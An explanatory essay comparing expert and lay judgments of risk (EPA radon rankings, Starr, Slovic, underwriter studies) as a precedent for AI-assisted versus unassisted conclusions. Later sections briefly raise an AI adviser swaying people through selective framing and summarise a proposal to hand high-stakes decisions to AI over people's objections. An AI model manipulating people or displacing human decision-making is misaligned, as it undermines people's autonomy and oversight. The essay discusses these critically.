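# Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk as a Precedent for AI-Assisted and Unassisted Conclusions

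## Why compare AI-assisted conclusions with expert judgments of risk?

Experts and the public often disagree about which hazards are dangerous, and since the 1970s psychologists, economists and lawyers have argued about why. In a well-known case from 1986, Lee Thomas, the administrator of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), asked about 75 of the agency's senior managers and specialists to compare 31 environmental problems and work out which did the most harm. The EPA's specialists ranked indoor radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground into houses, among the worst. In opinion polls from the same period, Americans put radon at the bottom of their health worries and hazardous waste sites and radioactive waste near the top.

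The argument over gaps like this one bears on a newer kind of disagreement. Some people now think through moral and political questions with the help of an AI system and others do so without one, and the two groups may reach different conclusions. Many people once assumed that when experts and the public disagreed about risk, the experts were right, and researchers have had decades to test that assumption. People could easily make a similar assumption about the group that used AI.

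### Hazards, risks and expected fatalities

A hazard is a threat to people or to things they value. *Risk Perceptions* (Bostrom, 1997) explains that formal definitions of risk combine how likely the harm is with how large it would be. In this debate, an expert is someone with professional training in the hazard, and a lay judgment is made by someone without that training. These labels depend on the hazard, so a toxicologist is an expert on solvents but a layperson on bridges.

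Experts often combine the likelihood and size of a harm into a single number. For hazards that kill, that number is usually expected fatalities, the average number of deaths a hazard causes, or is estimated to cause, in a year. If *N* people face a hazard and each has a probability *p* of dying from it in a given year, expected fatalities are *N* × *p*. Expected fatalities are ten a year both when ten million people each have a one-in-a-million chance of dying and when a thousand people each have a one-in-a-hundred chance, although each person in the smaller group is in far more danger.

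### What the agency's experts and the public ranked

The EPA task force looked separately at cancer, other illness, ecological damage and what it called welfare effects, such as damage to materials, and never combined the four. The numbers are clearest for cancer. For *Unfinished Business* (1987), the EPA report that presented the results, a work group estimated how many cancer cases many of the problems caused nationwide each year, then ranked the problems. These estimates are similar to expected fatalities, though some people survive cancer. The table shows them alongside a March 1990 US poll from a textbook summary, *Comparing perceptions of risk*.

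| Problem | Experts' cancer rank | Estimated cancer cases a year | Public calling it "very serious" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor radon | 1 (tied) | 5,000–20,000 | 17% |
| Other indoor air pollution | 4 (tied) | 3,500–6,500 | 22% |
| Hazardous waste sites | 8 (inactive), 13 (active) | just over 1,000 (inactive), probably under 100 (active) | 66% |
| Leaking storage tanks | 19 | under 1 | 54% |
| Nuclear accidents | no rank | no estimate | 60% |
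| Radioactive waste | no rank | no estimate | 58% |

The last two rows need careful reading because EPA's experts did not rank nuclear accidents or radioactive waste at all, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein notes in *The Laws of Fear* (2001). The public therefore had no expert ranking to disagree with on those two problems. The actual disagreement was over waste sites and radon, and even that comparison is imprecise, because the polls the task force used, which the Roper Organization ran between 1984 and 1986, had no separate question about radon. In the Roper results that Frederick Allen, a member of the task force, published in EPA Journal (1987), chemical waste disposal ranked first of fifteen problems, indoor air pollution tenth and global warming last.

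The experts' numbers were rough too. For inactive waste sites, the work group looked at six chemicals and 35 sites, then scaled up to about 25,000 sites. Workers' exposure to chemicals tied with radon for first place, although the group estimated only about 250 cases a year. That estimate covered four substances, and workers may be exposed to more than 20,000, so the group used professional judgment to account for the rest. In 1990 EPA's Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside scientists, reassessed the same problems. According to Leslie Roberts (1990), in *Science*, its health specialists refused to put the problems in strict order, but the board as a whole still considered radon a serious threat and placed hazardous waste in the middle of the list or lower. The reassessment therefore supported the broad contrast, though the difference between rank 8 and rank 13 is too uncertain to rely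 on.

Government spending followed the public's ranking of risks. According to Roberts, in 1987 the EPA was spending several billion dollars on waste cleanup but only several million on indoor air pollution and climate change. Congress had written environmental laws one problem at a time as public concern arose, and by 1990 an EPA official estimated that spending required by those laws, together with wages and rent, took up about 80% of the agency's budget. *Reducing Risk* (1990), the report by the EPA's advisory board, also described Congress and the agency as paying most attention to the problems the public thought riskiest.

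The task force measured only the harm that remained after existing controls, so waste sites may have ranked low partly because billions were already being spent on them. The ranking doesn't measure how dangerous the sites would have been without that spending, so it does not follow that the money was wasted.

### The error reading and the value reading

Two explanations of such gaps recur throughout the debate: the less informed group has the facts wrong (the error reading), or the two groups give weight to different things (the value reading).

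Allen called the error reading the most obvious. On this reading, the public ranked the risks differently because it lacked the task force's information. Radon has no colour or smell, and it kills people one at a time through a disease with other, better-known causes, whereas a field of leaking drums makes dramatic television footage. People tend to overestimate dramatic and well-publicised causes of death and to underestimate familiar ones, and the polls fit that pattern. Some of the findings surprised even the task force's members, so the public probably didn't know them already. If the error reading is right, someone who learned the figures in the table should move radon up and waste sites down. Allen similarly predicted that people would probably rank global warming much higher if more of them knew about it.

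On the value reading, the public cared about things the experts left out. In an interview in the same issue of EPA Journal, Thomas said that the public puts great weight on whether a risk is voluntary, familiar and fairly shared, and that the agency's comparison had included none of these. In Allen's words, the experts and the public "were answering somewhat different questions." A company put the drums in the field without the neighbours' agreement. The neighbours gained little from it, and the groundwater beneath them may stay polluted for a very long time. The radon in the basement, by contrast, occurs naturally. A person could know both cancer estimates and still want the government to deal with the drums first.

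EPA's cancer group ranked problems mainly by the total number of cases nationwide, but its members acknowledged that a very high risk to a few people might also be unacceptable, even if few cases were expected. They noted that individual risks near waste sites could be very high. Someone who ranks hazards by the risk to the person in greatest danger, rather than by total cases, will rank waste sites higher without getting any facts wrong.

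One piece of the Roper data seems to favour the value reading. Of the people interviewed, 76% called chemical waste disposal a "most serious" environmental problem, but only 36% knew of toxic waste problems in their own community and only 16% thought the waste was close enough to their home to threaten their health. Most of those who were worried therefore did not think they were in danger themselves, and they may have objected to what was happening to other people. The error reading could still be right, because someone who feels safe at home can wrongly believe that toxic waste is killing tens of thousands of people elsewhere, and the poll did not include a question about the number of deaths.

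Both readings can be true of the same ranking, and Thomas and Allen each partly accepted both. If the public has made a mistake, good information should close the gap with the experts, and a government has some reason to discount the public's ranking until it does. But the gap should outlast the information if the public cares about things the experts left out, and a government that discounts the public's ranking is then overruling its citizens' values. Psychologists had already begun asking people to rate hazards for dread, control and fairness as well, because a poll about seriousness alone cannot distinguish the two readings.

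### Conclusions reached with an AI adviser

Disagreements between people with and without AI help resemble those between experts and laypeople. An assisted conclusion is one that people reach with an AI system supplying information or argument, and an unassisted conclusion is one they reach on the same question without it. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2025), for example, had 217 university students discuss a dilemma about self-driving cars in groups of three. Some groups had an AI teammate that supported them, some had one that took the contrary side, and some had no AI.

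Proposals for such assistance cover both personal decisions and the future of humanity. *AI as IA* (2025), a survey of ways to enhance human thinking, describes a moral adviser of the kind proposed by the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu, which would work out what a person's stated values imply. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord describe a "long reflection", a period in which humanity would work out what it values before doing anything irreversible, and other writers have suggested that AI could speed up the philosophical and strategic thinking this would take. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog goes further, proposing that AI systems eventually make most high-stakes decisions, after a period in which people make them mostly in consultation with AI.

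The argument for that last proposal depends heavily on the error reading. Bentham's Bulldog expects well-built AI systems to exceed people in virtue, intelligence and speed, and so to be more likely to answer hard moral questions correctly. People might well refuse to believe an answer that clashed with their own views. Bentham's Bulldog counts this as a reason against leaving people in control, but a critic could take the refusal as a sign that the AI system had missed something.

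Other researchers use an unassisted group for comparison. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) reports an experiment with 4,088 Americans, most of whom discussed policy proposals with one of six AI models. The researchers compared the resulting changes of opinion with those from earlier deliberative polls on the same proposals. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions competing experts, and the organisers measure opinions before and after. Hewitt and colleagues argue that if AI models changed people's opinions very differently, this would raise concerns about bias or manipulation, but they accept that some AI influence might improve people's understanding more than the polls do. A gap between the groups would therefore be a reason to investigate, but it would not show which group had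 gone wrong.

We need to examine the inference that when assisted and unassisted conclusions differ, the assisted one is right because the people who reached it were better informed.

Suppose two panels of residents from the same poor town consider whether to accept a radioactive waste storage site in return for a large yearly payment. The panel with an AI adviser votes yes, and the panel without one votes no. The votes alone are consistent with both the error reading and the value reading. On the error reading, the second panel overestimated the chance of a leak, and the adviser's figures kept the first panel from making the same mistake. On the value reading, the first panel focused on expected fatalities because of the adviser's figures, while the second kept asking whether richer places should be able to pay a poor town to take their waste.

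They are also consistent with the adviser having swayed people by how it framed the facts, which had little part in the EPA case. An AI adviser chooses which facts to mention and replies to each doubt in one conversation, while the experts who ranked radon had no such exchange with the people answering the poll. The first panel may have changed its mind because it learned something or because the adviser's framing swayed it, and its members may be unable to tell which. So it is, if anything, harder to infer that assisted conclusions are right because they are better informed than it was for expert ones.

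The older dispute is also easier to study because experts and the public disagreed partly about quantities, such as the number of lung cancers that radon causes. Researchers can improve their estimates of such quantities and find out who was closer. The two panels disagree partly about quantities too, such as the probability of a leak. But if both panels accepted the same probability and still voted differently, better measurement of leaks would not show which panel was right about the payment.

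## How do experts and the public differ when they judge risk?

Researchers first studied which risks the public accepts by looking at what people did. The engineer Chauncey Starr (1969), in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, treated accident statistics as a record of society's choices. If people keep skiing even though it kills some of them, they presumably think the benefit is worth that much risk.

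### Starr's inference from behaviour

Starr measured an activity's risk in deaths per person per hour of exposure, and its benefit in money per person per year. Some activities, such as skiing and private flying, were voluntary. Starr counted others, including electric power, commercial aviation and, more debatably, motor vehicles, as involuntary because society largely imposes them. For the same benefit, the voluntary activities were roughly 1,000 times as risky as the involuntary ones, and Starr concluded that the public will accept that much more risk when it is voluntary. The acceptable risk also seemed to grow with about the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

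Both conclusions depend on the assumption that society had already found an acceptable balance between benefits and deaths through trial, error and correction. Starr also had to assume that this balance would last long enough to guide decisions about new technologies. Under these assumptions, the public accepts whatever level of risk it lives with, so on average it can't be wrong. This is almost the reverse of reading the public's judgments as errors.

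*Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) points out that accident records show the actual level of a risk, but people decide based on the level they perceive. A driver who doesn't know how many people die in cars has not accepted the death rate in any useful sense. Starr had also noticed that more people travelled by car as driving became safer, and he took the level at which the risk settled to be the level society found acceptable. But Otway and Cohen noted that Americans' disposable income grew about fourfold while car use grew about sevenfold, so many people may have started driving because they could now afford a car.

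The thousandfold figure also has a mathematical problem. Otway and Cohen fitted new curves to Starr's data and found that risk rose as the 1.8 power of benefit for voluntary activities and about the sixth power for involuntary ones. If *B* is the benefit, the ratio of voluntary to involuntary risk is then proportional to *B*^1.8 ÷ *B*^6, or *B*^−4.2. This ratio shrinks quickly as the benefit grows, and it equals one where the two curves cross. It could stay constant at 1,000 only if both powers were the same.

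Otway and Cohen admitted that the new curves aren't reliable either. The involuntary group had only three usable data points, because the fourth, natural hazards, had no benefit assigned to it. Starr valued electric power at about $1,000 per person per year, while another reasonable method gave about $100. Otway and Cohen still thought that personal control and the chance to avoid a risk mattered a good deal to people, but they called any numerical ratio based on these data speculative.

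### Asking people directly

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues replaced accident statistics with a questionnaire, which they gave to Oregon members of a civic organisation, the League of Women Voters, and to their husbands. This began the psychometric paradigm, in which people rate many hazards on numerical scales and researchers analyse statistically what predicts their ratings of risk. In *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016), Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013, keeping the wording as close to the original as they could.

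The questionnaire covered 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations and bicycles to handguns and nuclear power. Some participants judged only how much each one benefits society, and others judged only its risk. Everyone then decided whether the present level of each risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer the activity would have to be. The researchers calculated an acceptable level of risk for each activity by dividing its perceived risk by how many times safer people wanted it to be. For example, an activity with a risk score of 50 that people wanted to be five times safer had an acceptable level of 10.

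If Starr's assumption were correct, most people should have been content with most of the risks around them. In 1978, participants were content in only 40% of their judgments. In half they wanted the activity to be safer, and in 10% they thought it could be riskier. They were a fairly liberal, environmentally minded group, which may have made them more likely to want greater safety. In the 2013 sample, people called the present risk acceptable in 66% of judgments and wanted more safety in 26%. Fox-Glassman and Weber think the change probably reflects real improvements in safety, although the two samples also differ in other ways.

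Starr's other claims found limited support. Acceptable risk rose only weakly with perceived benefit in 1978, and the relationship was not significant in 2013. How voluntary a hazard was had almost no correlation with how risky the 1978 participants thought it was (0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). But people could still have demanded more protection from involuntary hazards without thinking them more dangerous, which is closer to what Starr had claimed.

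### Comparing lay people with experts

The 1978 study included no experts. *Rating the Risks* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1979) used the same 30 hazards to compare three lay groups with 15 professional risk assessors, though critics later questioned the assessors' expertise. The lay groups were League of Women Voters members, college students, and members of the Active Club, an organisation of business and professional people.

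Participants considered the risk of dying from each of 30 activities and technologies, counting everyone it might kill. For motor vehicles, this included cyclists and pedestrians whom drivers hit. Participants ranked the items by risk, gave the least risky one a score of 10, and scored the others in proportion, so a score of 200 meant 20 times as risky as the least risky item. The researchers encouraged them to check each score against their others and adjust the scores until they seemed right.

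The three lay groups agreed about a lot. They all thought motorcycles, other motor vehicles and handguns were very risky, and home appliances, power mowers and vaccinations fairly safe. But they also disagreed with each other in ways that a single ranking for "the public" would have hidden. The Active Club members were much less worried about pesticides and spray cans than the others were, and the students were more worried about contraceptives and food preservatives.

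The experts thought electric power, surgery, swimming and X-rays were riskier than the lay groups did, and police work and mountain climbing much less risky. The most striking disagreement was over nuclear power, which the League members and the students ranked first, the Active Club members eighth and the experts twentieth. But the experts ranked X-rays seventh, while the lay groups ranked them between seventeenth and twenty-fourth, so the experts did not consistently see less risk than the lay groups, even from radiation.

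Slovic and colleagues next compared the scores with technical estimates of annual deaths, which they found for 25 of the 30 hazards. Some estimates, such as the one for handguns, came from counts of known victims, but others, such as the one for nuclear power, came from uncertain calculations. The correlation between perceived risk and annual deaths was 0.92 for the experts, 0.62 for the League members, 0.50 for the students and 0.56 for the Active Club. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in each group's scores that a straight-line relationship with annual deaths accounts for. That share was about 85% for the experts, but only 25% to 38% for the lay groups.

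The researchers concluded that the experts equated a hazard's risk with the number of people it kills each year. The lay groups' weaker correlations fit both the error reading and the value reading. Someone who favours the error reading can point out that the instructions were about the risk of dying, so anyone who rated a hazard higher for being frightening had misunderstood the task. That is a reasonable objection to the scores, but it doesn't show whether those people were wrong about which hazards deserve attention, because they weren't asked that.

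### Why nuclear power and X-rays came out so differently

All four groups also rated the hazards on nine characteristics that other researchers had suggested might matter. The table gives the average ratings of nuclear power and X-rays on the same nine scales from Fox-Glassman and Weber's 2013 repeat of the study.

| Meaning of 1 and of 7 on the scale | Nuclear power | X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| People take the risk voluntarily (1) or involuntarily (7) | 5.1 | 3.9 |
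| Harm is immediate (1) or delayed (7) | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| Those exposed know the risk precisely (1) or not at all (7) | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Science knows the risk precisely (1) or not at all (7) | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Those exposed cannot control the risk (1) or can (7) | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| The risk is new (1) or old (7) | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| It kills people one at a time (1) or in large numbers at once (7) | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| People have learned to live with it (1) or dread it (7) | 5.3 | 2.5 |
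| A mishap is certain not to be fatal (1) or certain to be fatal (7) | 5.7 | 3.2 |

By 2013 people thought science understood the two technologies about equally well. Their ratings of the two differed most on whether each could kill many people at once, whether people dread it, and whether a mishap would be fatal. In the 1979 study participants had rated nuclear power even worse, at or near the undesirable end of every scale. Many also believed that it could kill more than 10,000 people in a single disastrous year.

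Across all 30 hazards, the lay groups gave higher risk scores to the ones they rated as dreaded and likely to be fatal. For the League members and the students, those two ratings and each group's estimates of deaths in a normal year and in a disastrous one predicted the scores almost perfectly (the combined correlation was 0.95). The experts' risk scores were unrelated to any of the nine characteristics.

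Yet the experts' average ratings of the characteristics were much like everyone else's. They agreed that nuclear power was involuntary, hard to control, potentially catastrophic and dreaded, and still ranked it twentieth for risk. This seems to favour the value reading, because both groups saw the same features but only the public counted them as part of the risk. The agreement about dread is weaker evidence, because that scale measured whether *people* dread a hazard, and an expert who felt calm about nuclear power could still give it a 7.

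### How nine characteristics become two factors

Several of the nine scales overlap. For instance, people who rate a risk as voluntary usually also rate it as well known and controllable. If two scales always rose and fell together, one number could replace both. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding a few new scales, called factors, that can approximately reproduce all the old ones.

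Suppose *z* is a hazard's rating on one of the nine scales, after the researchers have put all the scales into the same units. With two factors, the method looks for the best approximation of the form

*z* ≈ *aF* + *bG*

where *F* and *G* are the hazard's scores on the two factors. The numbers *a* and *b*, called loadings, belong to the scale rather than to the hazard, and show how closely that scale goes with each factor. The first factor captures as much as possible of the variation in all nine sets of ratings, and the second captures as much as possible of what is left.

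In the 2013 data, the dread scale had loadings of −0.20 on one factor and 0.90 on the other. The squares of these loadings add up to 0.85, so the two factors account for 85% of the variation among hazards on that scale. They account for 84% across all nine scales, compared with 80% in 1978, so two factor scores per hazard preserve most of the information in its nine ratings.

The computer calculates only the loadings, so the researchers named the factors themselves. They used "dread risk" for the factor that combines dread, lack of control, catastrophic potential and fatal consequences, and "unknown risk" for the one that combines newness, delayed effects and poor understanding. Later studies with longer lists of characteristics found that an unfair distribution of risks and benefits also belonged to dread risk, and that being hard to observe belonged to unknown risk. The original questionnaire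 had no scale for fairness, so we can't tell from the 1979 ratings how much it mattered.

The characteristics that make up each factor have also changed. In the 1978 analysis, dread loaded about equally on both factors, and involuntariness went almost entirely with what researchers now call unknown risk. By 2013, involuntariness loaded about equally on the two, and dread had moved to the second factor. The 1979 study found the same two factors in all four groups after rotation, a step that makes each scale go mainly with one factor so that the factors are easier to name. The finding that two factors are enough has lasted, but exactly which characteristics belong to each is less certain.

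Nuclear power was extreme on both factors in the 1970s. By 2013 it had fallen to tenth of the 30 hazards on unknown risk, but it still had the second-highest average risk score, after handguns. The overall ranking of perceived risk changed little between 1978 and 2013, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two orders.

In one result from 2013, hazards with higher scores on dread risk seemed riskier to people, as expected, but those with higher scores on unknown risk seemed less risky, by about the same amount. This conflicts with the common belief that people fear whatever is unfamiliar. It may be partly because people rated the poorly understood hazards on this list, such as food colouring, as unlikely to kill anyone. With only 30 hazards, it is hard to separate characteristics that occur together. The correlations also do not show that the factors cause the risk scores, since people might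 dread a hazard because they already think it is dangerous.

All of this analysis uses group averages, which make the public seem to agree more than it does. A pattern that describes the average ranking very well may not describe any particular person. On a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, the 2013 participants' risk rankings scored only 0.37. Those of the League members and their husbands, a less varied group, had scored 0.50.

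### How Slovic's interpretation changed

*Rating the Risks* opens with a warning that if people misjudge hazards, efforts to protect the public and the environment will probably be misdirected. Much of the article treats the gap between experts and the public mainly as public misjudgment that needs correcting, even though the research behind it had found that lay people seemed to care about more than annual deaths.

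By the time of *Perception of risk*, a 1987 article in *Science*, Slovic had moved much closer to the value reading. Slovic wrote that there was "wisdom as well as error" in the public's attitudes. Lay people sometimes lacked information, but their idea of risk was richer than the experts' and included legitimate concerns that expert assessments usually left out. Slovic also warned that even well-meant policies might fail if regulators did not understand how the public thinks about hazards. In 2016, Slovic remarked on how harsh the first article had been.

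The evidence about the 30 hazards had not changed much, and the 1987 article included the same rankings. Slovic had mainly changed how he interpreted them. In 1979, a correlation of 0.5 or 0.6 between people's judgments and annual deaths seemed to show that people had the facts wrong. But if risk properly includes control and catastrophe, we should expect roughly the same correlation from people who know the facts well. Likewise, the experts' correlation of 0.92 shows that they judged risk well only if risk means expected fatalities.

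The data do not show which of these meanings of risk is better. Someone deciding how many hospital beds a region needs has good reason to count deaths and ignore dread, while the neighbours of a waste site have reason to care about more than deaths. Slovic's later position allows for both, but it also makes the public harder to criticise, because a defender can explain almost any ranking by saying that people were weighing something else.

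### Experts, the public and AI

*Charting the AI perception gap* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2026) used the psychometric method to compare experts' and lay people's views of AI. It surveyed 1,110 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of whom worked in Germany. Each participant rated 15 short scenarios drawn at random from a set of 71, which included AI creating many jobs, acting according to moral concepts and regarding humans as a threat. They rated how likely each scenario was within ten years, how risky and how useful it was, and how good or bad it would be overall.

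The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100. They give these averages in an earlier version of the article, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025):

| Average rating | Academic experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Risk | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Benefit | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Overall value | −4.0 | −19.7 |

The experts thought the developments were more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did. On average they still judged them slightly negatively, which is less surprising because the list included outcomes as bad as AI destroying humanity. The two groups largely agreed about which developments were more likely than others (a correlation of 0.73). The public gave higher odds than the experts to AI destroying humanity, escaping human control and making people lonely. The experts gave higher odds to AI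 improving health, but also to AI favouring certain groups of people.

Brauner and colleagues then worked out how much weight each group gave to risk and benefit when judging overall value. If *R* is a person's average rating of risk and *B* their average rating of benefit, both on a scale from −1 to +1, the best-fitting equations were:

Experts: value = −0.101 − 0.195*R* + 0.623*B*

Public: value = −0.036 − 0.361*R* + 0.703*B*

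Both groups gave more weight to benefit than to risk, about 3.2 times as much among experts and 1.9 times as much among the public. If two people saw the same benefit in AI but one rated its risk 10 points higher on the 200-point scale, that person's verdict would be about 2 points lower if both were experts and 3.6 points lower if both were members of the public.

Brauner and colleagues conclude that AI research and development may neglect the public's priorities about risk. The public's average verdict was lower because the two groups rated AI's risks and usefulness differently, not because they weighted those ratings differently. Putting the public's average risk and benefit ratings into the experts' equation gives about −20 on the larger scale, almost the same as the public's actual verdict of −19.7. Putting the experts' ratings into the public's equation gives about 0, slightly better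 than the experts' own −4. The different weights still seem to fit the value reading, in which one group cares more about risk.

We can't conclude from this difference that the public overestimates the risks and underestimates the benefits. The scenarios were about the next ten years, so nobody could check the answers against known figures like the annual death counts in *Rating the Risks*. The risk question was also about the danger to the participant *personally*. An AI researcher may have less to fear from AI than a translator or a call-centre worker does, so both could answer accurately and still disagree.

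The experts' qualifications are another reason for caution. Sixty-two of the 119 described themselves as having basic knowledge of AI or being well informed, rather than as experts or recognised authorities. The researchers found participants partly through their professional networks, so the sample may not represent AI researchers generally. Knowing how to build an AI system also doesn't necessarily make someone good at predicting its effects on courts or friendships.

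Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a larger American comparison, found a similar gap in optimism, along with several areas of agreement. Pew surveyed both groups in the summer and autumn of 2024. According to Communications of the ACM's *What Do You Think About AI?*, the sample included 5,410 adults and 1,013 experts, whom Pew found among the authors and presenters at AI conferences. Of the experts, 47% were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 11% of the public. About three quarters of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. Job losses seriously worried 56% of the public and 25% of the experts.

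On other questions, experts and the public gave similar answers. In each group, 55% were highly worried about bias. Inaccurate information from AI worried 70% of experts and 66% of the public. 56% of experts and 58% of the public feared that the US government would regulate AI too little rather than too much, and over half of each group had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Since the people who understand the technology best share so many of the public's worries, those worries probably don't come simply from a lack of understanding.

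The experts also disagreed among themselves. Of those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Of the male experts, 53% were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 30% of the female experts. An average "expert view" therefore depends on who is in the sample, just as the average lay view did in 1979. The difference between university and company experts could reflect what each group knows, whom they trust, or who pays them.

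In some surveys, experts are more worried than the public. Imagining the Digital Future's *Comparing general public views with expert opinions* reports that 79% of technology experts expected AI's effect on privacy to be more negative than positive, compared with 66% of the public. The gap was much larger for wealth inequality, at 70% of experts and 37% of the public. But the public was more pessimistic about employment, at 55% compared with 43% of experts. Experts may be optimistic about what AI can do and still expect its benefits to be distributed unfairly.

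More recent discussions of the gap still rely heavily on Pew's 2024 survey, although AI systems have improved greatly since then. Rossi (2026), in *When experts and the public see AI differently*, notes that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index used the same survey to show that experts were more optimistic than the public about medical care, education, jobs and the economy. Eileen Yam, Pew's director of science and society research, discussed the findings with the podcaster Robert Wiblin in September 2025. According to the published summary of their conversation, much of the public's unease comes from fears that AI will weaken basic human abilities and that nobody can really control it. Lack of control also helped make nuclear power seem so risky in the 1970s.

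Some AI researchers explain the gap much as *Rating the Risks* did at first. Roshni Modhvadia of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told Communications of the ACM about a University College London survey in which AI researchers tended to assume that the public distrusts AI because people know too little about it. Social scientists call this a deficit model, which is a version of the error reading. In the institute's research with the Alan Turing Institute, Modhvadia found that people held detailed views about what particular uses of AI might mean for society without needing to know how the systems work. The research also found large gaps in awareness, with only 18% of the British adults surveyed knowing that AI might help decide eligibility for welfare benefits.

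## Are experts more accurate, and are their judgments free of values?

The error reading is most persuasive if experts judge risks more accurately than other people. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed the nine studies that had compared the two groups and found little evidence that experts are more accurate. They also found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, even though most of the nine studies had reported large differences.

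### Weaknesses in the nine studies

The experts in these studies included toxicologists, nuclear scientists, computer scientists and safety managers from the oil and gas industry. According to Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, seven of the nine studies reported substantial differences between experts and the public, and the experts usually saw less risk. In one of the two exceptions, undergraduates rated the political riskiness of countries much as professional analysts did. But only *Rating the Risks*, with its 15 risk assessors, compared both groups' answers with real death rates.

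The common belief that experts are more accurate rested on the judgments of 15 people, a group small enough for two or three unusual members to noticeably change the average. The 15 came from different fields and judged 30 hazards, including spray cans, mountain climbing and nuclear power. Nobody has professional training in all of these, so the experts were probably laypeople on most of the hazards.

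Wright and colleagues suggest that this may be why the group differed so much from the experts in other studies. It gave 26 of the 30 hazards higher risk scores than any lay group did. The scoring method may also have contributed, because the lowest score was fixed at 10 and the experts spread their other scores over a much wider range, which tends to push scores up.

The lay groups may also have known more about deaths than their scores reflect, because the researchers did not clearly tell them that annual deaths were the standard.

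The later studies mostly used specialists in the hazard concerned, but confounding was a problem. Experts differ from the public in sex, age and education as well as training, and all three are related to how people judge risk. Thomson, Önkal and colleagues (2004), in *Aviation Risk Perception*, cite a Dutch study of the millennium bug, the computer failures feared at the start of 2000. Of the computer experts, 93% were men and 88% were highly educated, compared with 63% and 41% of the lay group. The experts were about ten years younger on average. Men tend to rate hazards as less risky than women do, so a group like this might see less risk even if its members knew nothing about computers.

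Researchers can avoid this by choosing lay people who match the experts. But most computer experts are young, highly educated men, so researchers would learn less from a matched comparison about the disagreement between actual experts and the actual public.

Confounding probably doesn't explain every gap between experts and lay people. Neil, Malmfors and Slovic's *Intuitive Toxicology* summarises a survey of 170 American toxicologists and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. The college-educated residents gave answers only slightly closer to the toxicologists' than the other residents did. If general education were the main reason for the gap, their answers should have been much closer.

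Rowe and Wright's conclusion is also limited. They found little evidence that experts are more accurate, which leaves open the possibility that experts are. The studies they reviewed tested people's own judgments, whereas a government agency can usually consult records and models. Someone could accept the whole review and still trust an official count of road deaths over a neighbour's guess.

### Underwriters and students

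Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments of risk*, designed a fairer test. Their experts were all life underwriters, who decide whether an insurance company should insure someone's life and at what price, and so think about causes of death for a living. The laypeople were university students. The researchers asked both groups how often various events kill people, avoiding the ambiguous word "risk".

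They asked about two probabilities. The marginal probability is the chance that a person will die of a particular condition. The conditional probability is the chance that someone will die of the condition if they get it. The two are related as follows:

*p*(dying of it) = *p*(getting it) × *p*(dying of it, if one gets it)

Suppose half the population catches a mild infection that kills one in 10,000 of those infected, and one person in 100,000 gets a rare disease that kills half its victims. The marginal probability of death is one in 20,000 for the infection and one in 200,000 for the disease. The infection kills ten times as many people, although the disease is far deadlier to those who have it. Underwriters deal mostly with conditional probabilities, since they often have to decide about an applicant who already has a condition. The chief underwriter told the researchers that these questions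 captured the essence of the job.

The students and the underwriters both ranked the events in roughly the right order on both probabilities, but overestimated the probabilities. When they estimated one event at a time, the students did no worse than the underwriters.

The researchers also asked people to compare pairs of events, judging which one killed more people and how many times more. The underwriters were slightly better at picking the deadlier event, but this difference could easily have been due to chance. They were significantly better at judging how many times deadlier it was, though both groups underestimated the ratios. For example, someone might think one disease kills ten times as many people as another when it really kills a hundred times as many.

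The experts therefore had a small but real advantage. The study doesn't show how large their advantage over the general public would be. University students are better educated than most people, which may have narrowed the gap. The students in the study were also probably younger than the underwriters and had less experience of illness, which may have widened it.

### When experience improves judgment

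Underwriters may have gained so little from their experience because they rarely find out whether they were right. An applicant might die 20 years into a 25-year policy, long after the underwriter has forgotten the case. Even then, one death doesn't show that a 5% estimate of the risk was too low. According to Wright and colleagues, insurers assess trainees by how closely their judgments match those of senior colleagues. Trainees can therefore do well by making the same mistakes as their seniors.

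Weather forecasters are in a much better position because they give a probability of rain and learn the next day whether it rained. This lets them become well calibrated, meaning that it rains on about 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance. In 1994 the psychologists Fergus Bolger and George Wright proposed that experts judge well only when the task resembles their normal work and they get usable feedback on it. They based this on a review in which experts had performed well in six studies and poorly in nine.

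People also have to pay attention to the feedback. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, but in one study they were no better calibrated than laypeople about how often different hands occur, perhaps because they had no reason to keep track. Feedback can also mislead people who act on their own predictions. A waiter who expects poor tips from customers who look stingy, and so gives them poor service, will get poor tips and conclude that the prediction was right. Similarly, if a safety regulator shuts down a plant, nobody finds out whether it would have exploded.

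By this reasoning, experts have the least chance to improve at judging rare catastrophes such as nuclear accidents. They may therefore have had no great advantage over the public on nuclear power, where the two groups disagreed most strikingly and where people were most inclined to defer to experts.

But Thomson and colleagues point out that people can learn from rare events if someone investigates each one carefully. When a Turkish army helicopter crashes, a committee examines the site, estimates how much each cause contributed, and sends a report to every unit. Pilots may also need fewer examples because the chance that a part will fail stays about the same for years, whereas the chance of rain changes daily.

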